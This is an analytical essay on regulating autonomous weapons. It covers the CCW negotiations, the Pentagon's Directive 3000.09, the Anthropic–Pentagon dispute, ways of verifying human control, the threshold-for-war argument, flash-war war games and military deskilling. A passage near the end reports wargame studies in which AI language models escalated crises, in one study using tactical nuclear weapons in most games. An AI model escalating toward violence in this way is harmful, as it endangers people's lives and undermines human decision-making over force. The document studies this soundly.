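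Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. She conceded that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right about procedure, because the experts previously had only to collect elements for the document and now have to write it. The conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, so a further deadlock was a real possibility. The campaigners are right that the disagreement over legal force has not changed.

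States that want a treaty argue that general law leaves too much to each government. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria also thought another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing. The seven sponsors of the fastest proposal held that states should settle the remaining points through negotiation because more discussion would only repeat old arguments.

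Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing reason for new limits. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods, which would leave no outside standard for judging whether control was missing. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the kind of harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that Russia actively obstructed tighter restrictions in November and dragged out the talks.

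The United States also opposes binding rules. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can lower the risk to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since treaties often take years to enter into force, but the United States proposed the slowest timetable of any, with a first version by the end of 2029.

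China has taken an ambiguous middle position. It supports developing rules within the CCW and welcomed the September report, but abstained in the General Assembly vote in October. In earlier talks it called weapons "unacceptable" only if they met several conditions, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they evolve by themselves. Most real weapons would not meet those conditions. The United Kingdom has said since 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". It wants the work to stay in the CCW, and in September it called for a mandate with broad support but did not ask for a treaty.

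On 29 October, the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament before the General Assembly's plenary votes, approved a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution is not binding, and it asked only for "an instrument", so the 163 governments that supported it would not necessarily all accept a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch counted a smaller but firmer group in September, when 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In November, the Guardian put the number of states favouring a new treaty at more than 100.

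A majority that large could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Japan's government has given the main reason for staying with consensus, that rules work only if the states with advanced technology take part. A treaty without the five opponents would leave their weapons unregulated, but even a CCW protocol adopted by consensus binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, three decades after its adoption. A treaty outside the CCW could still affect exporters, allies and the reputation of armies that stayed out. Waiting for consensus also lets the least willing government set the standard for everyone else.

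### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued the United States' own rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, long before the Geneva elements, and revised it on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires anyone to approve each strike. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

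"Judgment" also differs from "control" as many campaigners understand it. In a statement to the Geneva group, the US government (2020) said the directive's definitions focus on people's ability to rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. It added that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for deciding to use them. A commander who studies the area, the enemy and the weapon's test results before launching can therefore satisfy the directive without being able to call the weapon back. Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot supply the judgment reserved for operators.

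The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, including those responsible for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they must be satisfied that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its users intend, and that it will otherwise stop or prompt its users for new instructions. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

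Of the five weapons compared earlier, the ship's gun would be exempt from the review, while the radar-seeking munition and the swarm that hunts armed people would both have to pass it. The directive would not automatically forbid the swarm, so its approval would depend on what a few officials considered appropriate. This arrangement has an advantage over a vague treaty because identifiable people must decide before the weapon exists in large numbers. But if the Pentagon does not publish the reviews, nobody outside can tell whether they have ever stopped a weapon, or how often officials have waived them for an urgent need.

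Two documents from 2026 differ somewhat in direction. The targeting doctrine revised in April warns against relying too heavily on AI output and tells commanders to take supervision seriously, though American doctrine lets them depart from it in exceptional circumstances. In June a presidential memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. That deadline passed by the end of September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be the current rule. The order shows the limits of a national policy, which an administration can tighten or loosen in three months without the consent of Congress or any other country.

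### Limits set by suppliers

A developer can be stricter than its government by refusing to build something or by restricting how customers use it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The software helped analysts and did not fire weapons, but the employees argued that Google should not be in "the business of war". Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. The Pentagon continued with other companies, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System that American forces reportedly used against Iran in 2026.

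Autonomous weapons were central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic supplied its AI models for classified work, but its terms barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Officials said they did not want to use the models for either purpose, but that a private company must not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do.

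Anthropic refused in late February. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for them.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second statute, giving more weight to the military's choice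 of technology during a war than to the company's financial losses. These interim rulings dealt with the government's reaction and did not settle how far a supplier may restrict a military customer.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The company said its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause is no stricter than those rules, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which an officer can exercise before launch. OpenAI also said that the agreement fixed the standards in force at the time, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the clause.

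Whether suppliers should have such a veto depends partly on what they know that the customer does not. Anthropic's engineers can see how often a model invents facts or misreads an image, and an army that has only bought access may not be able to. A structural engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy lorries without usurping the transport ministry's authority. Similarly, a developer can reasonably refuse to supply a model for a task at which it expects the model to fail, particularly when the people whom failure would harm have no say in the contract.

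The democratic objection is also serious. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, whose views may change with the market, as Google's promise did. The Pentagon's strongest point is that an army cannot plan around software whose supplier may withdraw permission during an operation. Its case for the blacklisting is weaker, because a ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere.

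A defensible division of authority would let developers refuse a use in advance and disclose known weaknesses in the products they sell, but give them no say over individual missions. Even then, refusing a use would give them little control, because rivals can take over the contract and a small drone can find a target without a large language model. The drones examined in Ukraine ran on consumer minicomputers that anyone can resell.

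Governments can do more through their own purchasing. A note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the UNODA page describes procurement as the phase when armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If a ministry writes a maximum search time and a minimum review time into the contract, whichever company wins has to build the product to those limits.

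### Checking whether people are in control

Inspectors can count missiles or measure their range, but they cannot confirm human control by examining a weapon, because it depends on how the weapon is used. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in a software setting that determines whether the drone waits for a pilot to choose a target or searches for one by itself. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for a pilot, then change the software after they leave.

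Hardware can sometimes prove that a form of control was absent. If a drone has no receiver, nobody could have called it off in flight. But a receiver does not prove that anyone was watching, and a commander may have carefully limited the search before launch even if the drone had no receiver. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

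The CCW has no inspectorate, and the September report leaves investigation to national authorities. The December draft had asked for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations. By 3 September, In den Bosch had reduced the provision to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did, so its removal particularly weakens verification.

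Logs could still provide much of the evidence if armies kept them. A launch station could record who activated the weapon, when, with which software version and target profile, and for what area and duration. It could also store the information about civilians shown on the commander's screen. In the earlier example of the munition that hit a school bus, the log would show whether the commander had set the half-hour limit and whether the bus timetable was in the file, but not whether the commander had read the timetable or thought about it. For strikes that need approval, the time between the software's proposal and the officer's click is more revealing. An officer who approved 300 targets at three seconds each did not examine them, even if the procedure required it.

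The weapon's own record is harder to save, because a drone without a radio link loses its sensor data when it explodes. Engineers could add a protected memory like an aircraft's flight recorder, but this would add weight and expense, and the enemy might recover it and learn how to deceive the software. These are legitimate reasons for an army to leave out the device that would best document its conduct.

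An army could also falsify a log after a bad strike. A technical remedy is to run each day's log through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the log. The army gives the hash to a neutral body and keeps the log secret. If a court later obtains the log, it can run the same program and compare the hashes. This would reveal later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start or an attack that nobody logged.

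Test records can show whether a weapon is capable of staying within the limits its users set, for example whether it stopped searching after ten minutes in every trial, or how often it mistook tractors for tanks in snow. The results apply only to the software version tested, so inspectors would also have to check which version the army had installed. If 1% of a large stock of drones carried forbidden software, a random check of 100 would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 5%, the chance would exceed 99%. Such sampling can catch a careless army or a cheating contractor, but a government could evade it by reinstalling the forbidden software just before an attack.

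No army will show its logs to an enemy in wartime, and Turkey's statement on source code suggests that governments would also resist such a request in peacetime. It is more realistic to expect armies to show the logs to military prosecutors, courts and parliamentary committees. Exporting states could also get access by requiring buyers, as a condition of sale, to hand over logs after a suspected unlawful strike.

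## Whether autonomous weapons make war easier to start and harder to stop

The Geneva elements and Directive 3000.09 govern how armies use autonomous weapons, not when governments go to war. Many opponents fear that these weapons will lead to more wars, however carefully armies use them. Their reasoning, often called the threshold argument, runs as follows:

1. Leaders and voters shrink from war partly because their own soldiers will die in it.
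2. Autonomous weapons let a country fight with fewer of its soldiers at risk.
3. Leaders and voters therefore have less reason to hold back.
4. So countries will start more wars and be slower to end them.

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues that citizens will hesitate to consent to a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property, Kant wrote, gives up none of his banquets or hunts and can go to war for trivial reasons. Autonomous weapons relieve citizens of much of the fighting but not of the other burdens. Kant's argument also applies only where citizens' consent is needed, and Russia's government has fought in Ukraine for years despite enormous losses.

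### Soldiers' deaths and support for war

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews decades of American research on how casualties affect public support for war. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply with the first casualties and more slowly after that. Later work found that support for the intervention in Somalia was already falling before 18 soldiers died in one battle in 1993, though many people believe those deaths turned Americans against it. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that the public tolerates considerable losses if it expects to win. Deaths can even prolong a war. In Iraq, many politicians and voters wanted to fight on so that the dead would not have died in vain.

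Politicians seem to fear casualties more than voters do. In 1995 Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, over Bosnia, and his six days in hiding became a major news story. Hardly anyone paid attention when a Predator drone was shot down there that August. In 1999 NATO fought the Kosovo war without ground troops. A president who believes that voters will not forgive casualties may be more willing to use force with uncrewed weapons, even if that belief is wrong.

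### Experiments on drones

Walsh and Schulzke tested the third step by asking Americans about hypothetical attacks. In one experiment, participants read that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. Each participant's version of the story, chosen at random, mentioned drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. One group of 1,000 was representative of the US population, and another of 1,202 came from an online job market.

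People in both groups supported a drone attack more than one by ground troops, but no more than one by piloted aircraft. In the representative group, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower for an attack by troops than for one by drones, after adjusting for age, party and similar differences. Participants expected far more American casualties from the ground attack, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. This suggests that the soldiers' safety explains the difference. However, many people supported the attack whichever weapon they read about.

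A larger experiment combined the three kinds of attack with four purposes, and about 300 people read each of the 12 stories. Replacing drones with ground troops lowered the predicted chance that someone would agree with the attack by 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to restrain a foreign state, protect an allied government from rebels or stop atrocities. For counterterrorism, the drop was about half as large. People were more willing to risk soldiers' lives against a threat to themselves, so drones increased support most for wars that mattered less to them. Roughly 20% to 40% still opposed the drone attacks.

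Critics of drones also predict a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. If the critics are right, drones should be especially popular where a peaceful solution is still available, but Walsh and Schulzke did not find this pattern.

A follow-up by McDonald and Walsh (2020), *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, cast doubt on the main result too. Walsh had also worked on the earlier study. Leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from people who read about paratroopers. When participants in three new experiments learned that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, support for drones and ground troops no longer differed. The effect of drones on voters' support for using force is probably small, and may not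 exist.

An earlier experiment by Walsh suggests that voters also care about civilian deaths. It compared a raid likely to cause about 25 American casualties with drone strikes that would probably fail or would kill civilians. According to Lawfare, the prospect of civilian deaths may have reduced support the most. An autonomous weapon known for killing civilians might therefore make a war less popular, even if it saved soldiers' lives.

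All these experiments concerned drones with human pilots. People may react differently to weapons that choose their own targets, which were the least popular use of AI in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. The researchers did not ask about starting a war with such weapons, so their results cannot show whether unease about them would cancel out the appeal of keeping soldiers safer.

### How cheaper wars leave less room for a deal

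Even a modest fall in the expected losses from war can make war more likely when two governments are already close to fighting. Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Because both sides lose lives and money by fighting, there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. If they expect to lose less, there are fewer settlements that both would prefer to war.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units to each. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the territory in a war, while B thinks A's chance is 50%.

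| | War costs each side 15 | War costs each side 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least that A will accept | 70 − 15 = 55 | 70 − 5 = 65 |
| Most that B will give up | 50 + 15 = 65 | 50 + 5 = 55 |
| Possible settlements | A gets between 55 and 65 | None |

The two governments are equally overconfident in both columns, but only the cheaper war leaves them without a deal. New weapons can also increase overconfidence, because nobody has yet seen two largely autonomous armies fight.

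Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that war not only kills soldiers but also consumes money, disrupts trade and invites retaliation. If saving soldiers lowers the cost only from 15 to 13, A will settle for 57 and B will give up 63, so a deal is still possible. Against an enemy that can bomb cities, the other costs make up most of the total. The threshold effect should therefore be strongest in small interventions against opponents who cannot hit back. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun similarly thought drones would make small wars easier and major wars less likely.

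Armoured vehicles and air power also saved soldiers' lives, and few people want armies to give them up. Participants in the Yemen experiment supported piloted aircraft about as much as drones, perhaps because the United States had lost so few pilots in recent wars. So against weak enemies, autonomy adds little to what air power already provides. But these earlier inventions may also have made war easier to start. The Kosovo war, for example, might have been much harder to start if it had required an invasion.

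Saving soldiers is also good in itself, and an army wrongs its soldiers when it exposes them to needless danger. But that benefit must be weighed against the deaths in any additional wars. A hypothetical country might fight one war a decade, losing 1,000 soldiers and killing 10,000 people abroad. If autonomous weapons cut its losses to 100 soldiers per war but led it to fight three wars a decade, it would lose 300 soldiers and kill 30,000 people abroad. Its voters might reasonably consider the weapons a success, since most of the harm would fall on people who cannot vote there.

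Finally, cheap autonomous weapons could prevent wars by helping defenders. A small country with thousands of them could inflict heavy losses on an invader. In the bargaining example, higher losses for the attacker widen the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. This is probably the best objection to the threshold argument, but it is weaker if the attacker can use the same weapons, or can send machines instead of soldiers and so lose fewer lives.

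### Machines that react to one another

A war can also begin, or grow, without any leader wanting it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this danger, which people who study it sometimes call "flash wars". In a typical scenario, two navies send autonomous patrol boats into the same strait. One boat's software mistakes a sharp turn for the start of an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back, and shore batteries on both sides treat the shots as an assault. If each response takes two seconds, 300 responses could occur in the ten minutes that two governments might need to get the right people on the telephone.

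The usual analogy is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered most of that within about 20 minutes. US regulators found that a large automated order to sell futures had come when traders were already nervous. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which drove trading volume up and prices down without any program having to malfunction. The exchange then halted trading in these futures for five seconds, and the price steadied.

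The comparison with automated trading understates the danger of war in one way. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, and exchanges have cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but no outside authority can halt both sides in a war, and deaths can't be reversed. The comparison also overstates the danger, because a trading program can place thousands of orders a second from anywhere, while a patrol boat has a limited range and a few missiles, and soon runs out of targets or ammunition. A skirmish becomes a war only if more forces join in, and people usually decide that. The comparison fits best where armies have connected many long-range weapons in advance and set them to respond automatically.

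### What the war games found

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and its allies all had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves.

Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the Americans could not work out why. When the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China answered with a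 full-scale missile attack on the fleets, which withdrew.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame, with one side's moves provoking the other more than intended. The players' moves suggest other causes too. The Japanese and American side kept people in charge of its decisions but was the first to kill anyone. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was a minor step, but its opponents disagreed. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Such a signal is both convincing and dangerous because the sender gives up some of its ability to hold back.

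RAND ran a single exploratory wargame set in a future its designers had imagined. RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people did the fighting. But the side with people in charge lost the initiative. The result is not an estimate of how likely such a war is, and RAND recommended playing more games.

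Later games have focused on how people and AI models make decisions in a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the scenario, a new autonomous weapon misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The experts and models made broadly similar choices but differed in particular actions and in how much force they favoured. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account of a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, similarly describes an AI-enabled defensive system that brings China and the United States to the brink of war over Taiwan. The designers of both games scripted the machine's role in the crisis, so the games can show how people respond to an accident but not how often accidents will happen.

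In other games, AI models play against each other. In a study by Kenneth Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%, according to War on the Rocks. By contrast, the models in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) avoided war in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received additional tactical weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to know why their results differed from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and their models could make any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

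If they are right about the goal, the danger comes partly from the orders that people give. Either way, these results apply more to software that advises leaders than to weapons, because a drone that compares camera images with a target profile makes no decisions about nuclear war.

### Why each side might drop human approval

Governments that see these dangers may still give up human control of weapons if they expect their enemies to do so. According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon wrote in its revised targeting doctrine that the speed of warfare and its adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

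A simple game with invented scores shows the pressure on armies to remove human approval. Two armies each score 3 if both keep it. An army that removes it gains 2 points because it fires first, but loses 1 point for mistakes that a person would have caught. Its enemy loses 2 points.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A removes approval** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

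If army B keeps human approval, army A scores 4 by removing it and 3 by keeping it. If B removes it, A scores 2 by removing it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both remove it and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored by keeping it. This can happen even if neither army is reckless or wants a war. A promise to keep approval helps little if neither army can check what the other has done.

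The result changes if mistakes subtract 3 points instead of 1. An army that removes human approval while its enemy keeps it then scores 2 instead of 4, so keeping approval is the better choice whatever the enemy does. Mistakes can be that serious when weapons shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did in 2003, or draw a neutral country into the war.

The gain from speed also varies, and is negligible for planned strikes on fixed targets. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article lists cyber defence, missile defence and the systems that protect tanks from rockets among those that work at machine speed. Loitering munitions and many other mobile weapons are slow enough for people to stay involved, and according to the article, these slower weapons are likely to become the most common. The argument from speed is therefore weaker for most weapons than general claims about machine-speed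 war suggest. An army can also automate only its defences against incoming missiles and still require human approval for attacks on ships, aircraft and territory.

The war in Ukraine shows that armies can have another reason to stop requiring human approval of strikes. An army that is losing most of its remotely piloted drones to jamming will be tempted to use autonomous ones, even if its enemy still requires approval and there is plenty of time to decide.

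Repeated contact can also weaken the pressure to use automatic fire. Rivals who patrol the same sea for years each have something to lose by using it first, because the other side can respond. A side that expects to win a war in a week has little such reason to hold back, because it expects little further contact with its enemy.

### What a control rule would change

A rule on human control could interrupt the chain of reactions in the strait. It might forbid autonomous boats to fire on crewed vessels without approval, keep them out of contested waters, or require the shore batteries to wait for a person's order. Governments would then have minutes or hours to find out that the first shot was a mistake. If both sides obeyed, they would also avoid the worse outcome in the table above. The rule would not stop leaders from misreading each other or choosing to escalate, as the players who sank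 the submarine did.

A rule requiring human control would do much less to keep war from becoming easier to start. Having to approve every strike puts a pilot on another continent in no more danger. The weapons in Walsh and Schulzke's experiments had human pilots, so if they made war more attractive, they did so under human control. Under heavy jamming, a rule might force an army to keep some pilots near the front, where the enemy can kill them, but that risk is small compared with an infantry assault. Control rules could raise the threshold for war more noticeably if they made unmanned forces too slow or too vulnerable to win, which is one reason armies resist strict rules.

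Kant was concerned with consent, which legislatures can protect directly. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. Autonomous weapons would let presidents make that argument far more often. A law could prevent this by basing the requirement for a vote on how much force the country uses abroad, whether or not its soldiers are in danger.

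## How autonomous weapons change the military profession

An infantry platoon holding a trench watches the ground ahead, picks out targets, shoots and comes under fire. If drones and robots take over much of this, people will still have to decide where the machines may search and what they may attack, supervise and repair them, update their software when the enemy adapts, and jam or shoot down the enemy's machines. These jobs suit different people from those who are good at holding a trench, and they give soldiers a different experience of force. Both differences matter for any rule on human control, because soldiers will have to carry it out.

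### Ukraine's drone units and its shortage of infantry

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, a Ukrainian report on the branch, quotes a claim that it has 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel but makes 35% of the hits on enemy targets. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, the former defence minister, puts drones' share of all strikes at 95%. Both figures make the drone units look somewhat more effective than they are, because many other soldiers have jobs that don't involve attacking targets, such as driving lorries, cooking or training recruits.

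The war in Ukraine has so far turned many soldiers into pilots and technicians, but far fewer into supervisors of autonomous machines. David Roberts, who runs the British arm of the manufacturer ARX Robotics, says that operators control most ground robots there remotely. A robot may follow preset coordinates when it loses its link to the operator, according to JawaPos' *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* (2026), an Indonesian report. ARX is developing software that would let one soldier supervise several robots.

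The infantry is meanwhile short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in February 2026 front-line units often had 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some had only 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held five to ten kilometres. Livingstone writes that drones, ground robots, sensors and mines are replacing infantry in many cases.

Ukraine still needs soldiers because drones have not adequately replaced them. The Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026) describes a battalion near Pokrovsk that was at half strength in October, while the area it had to defend had doubled. Some troops had spent up to a year at the front with little chance of relief. Commanders also lacked the soldiers to exploit openings that drones had created. The battalion's deputy commander said it was hard to find specialists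 who could operate increasingly sophisticated equipment.

The shortage has causes other than technology, including desertion, draft evasion and, according to the analyst Taras Chmut, poor management of the troops Ukraine has. Ukraine is therefore an example of how an army uses machines when it is running out of people, and an army with enough infantry might make different choices.

### American plans and changes already made

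The United States has announced much larger changes than it has made.

| Change | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navy career category for robotics | Created in February 2024 for a small group of sailors |
| Army drone specialists and robotics technicians | Both jobs exist |
| Pentagon office for unmanned systems | Set up in July 2026 |
| Drone and robotics posts in all applicable Army units | Ordered on 1 October 2026 |
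| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Ordered on 1 October 2026, with no date, location or commander |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced on 30 September 2026, planned for October 2027 |

The Navy's new job category for robotics, described in Correll's *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* (2024), was an early step. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* created an office with oversight of two existing bodies, one that develops autonomous weapons and one that counters enemy drones. An Army memo, summarised in Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), directs planners to work out how autonomous systems fit into at least six kinds of unit, from armour to engineers.

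Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. It would be a four-star headquarters organised around a task instead of a region, as US Cyber Command is, with its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a memo of 30 November sets the timetable. The project's leaders were to direct the armed services on robotics careers by 4 December, confer with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

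In the autumn, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that the command "remains a concept". The president can create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. According to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress does not act. A Senate bill would create a similar command with dedicated career fields, but the House had not agreed to it.

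Career fields determine who will supervise these weapons in ten years. If promotion depends on flying hours or infantry command, ambitious officers will avoid robotics. Technical skill will not be enough. The head of training for the US Army's Special Forces wants more than drone pilots and mechanics, and Tucker (2026) emphasizes adaptation in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*. Hegseth drew much the same lesson from Ukraine, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Neither the published deadlines nor the Army's orders, as reported, cover how the new specialists will learn to judge whether an attack is right.

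### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this problem in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She borrowed the idea of deskilling from the history of work. When a machine takes over a craft, people lose the tasks through which they used to learn it, and employers stop valuing the skill. Vallor argued that the same can happen to moral skill:

1. Judging when to use force, and when to hold back, is a skill that people acquire through repeated practice.
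2. Soldiers get much of that practice by making such decisions in the course of their work.
3. Autonomous weapons take over many of these decisions.
4. So fewer soldiers acquire the skill, and armies may come to value it less.
5. The people who supervise the weapons come from the same armies, so they become less fit to supervise.

Vallor warned that deskilling remains a serious risk even if a human stays on the loop, which is troubling for supporters of human control. Unlike automation bias, which keeps an officer who could judge the target well from looking closely, deskilling leaves an officer unable to tell that the attack would be wrong even after looking closely.

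Suppose a lieutenant used to make 20 decisions about opening fire during a tour, and machines now make 18 of them. The lieutenant would need ten tours to get the same practice. Early trials may look reassuring because the first supervisors of autonomous weapons will have learned their judgement in older kinds of combat. The loss of judgement would appear years later, when they retire and people who have only ever supervised machines replace them.

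The first objection is that soldiers often learn bad habits from combat. In the survey that Arkin used, abuses were more common among angry troops. A frightened soldier who fires early at a checkpoint and is praised for it has practised the wrong thing. Many officers also serve for years without seeing combat, and their armies prepare them through exercises and law classes.

Supervision can also train skills that soldiers have little time to practise in a firefight. An officer who plans a search has to think about who uses the road, how good the intelligence is and what mistakes the weapon tends to make. Someone who watches a house for three days may learn more about the people in it than a patrol that storms it. Vallor herself later wrote about moral "upskilling" through technology. However, this objection works only if supervisors have time to deliberate, because an officer who approves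 a strike every few seconds only gets practice at agreeing with a computer.

Vallor's argument is philosophical, and she did not measure anyone's judgement. The West Point experiment slightly supports her critics, because cadets with little or no combat experience resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the cadets were identifying aircraft, a perceptual task they can do well without knowing when to spare someone.

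A better test would randomly assign new officers to infantry units or to units that supervise machines. Every year, both groups would judge the same simulated attacks, some sound, some unlawful, and some lawful but needlessly cruel. Researchers would count how many bad attacks each officer stopped and how many sound ones each rejected. If the supervisors fell steadily behind, Vallor would be right. If they kept up, with or without regular exercises, armies could treat deskilling as an ordinary training problem.

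### Courage and shared danger

Soldiers have long admired courage in the face of death above other military virtues, and someone who supervises weapons from an office has little chance to show it. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people such as drone operators, and ranked it above the Bronze Star, which many soldiers earn in combat. Veterans and members of Congress protested, and the Pentagon cancelled the medal two months later. Few critics denied that operators could do valuable work, but they objected to honouring it above work in which people risked their lives.

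People who supervise autonomous weapons may need moral courage more often. A captain who tells an impatient general that the software is probably wrong risks their career, and armies seldom reward officers for preventing a strike. Willingness to refuse orders also matters beyond the battlefield, because it can restrain rulers who give unlawful ones.

Some philosophers think soldiers are entitled to kill because they are in danger themselves. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn noted that most enemy soldiers, many of them conscripts, have done nothing to deserve death. On his account, soldiers may kill one another because each side puts the other at risk, so each acts in a kind of self-defence. If one side faces no risk, this justification fails. Its use of force then resembles policing, and police may not kill people merely for belonging to a group.

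The philosopher Bradley Strawser, writing about piloted drones in *Moral Predators* (2010), replied that armies owe their members protection and that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that serves no purpose. If a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed aircraft can, he argued, the army should send the drone. Similarly, it would be absurd for an army to send a sergeant to defuse a bomb by hand because using a robot would be unfair to the bomber.

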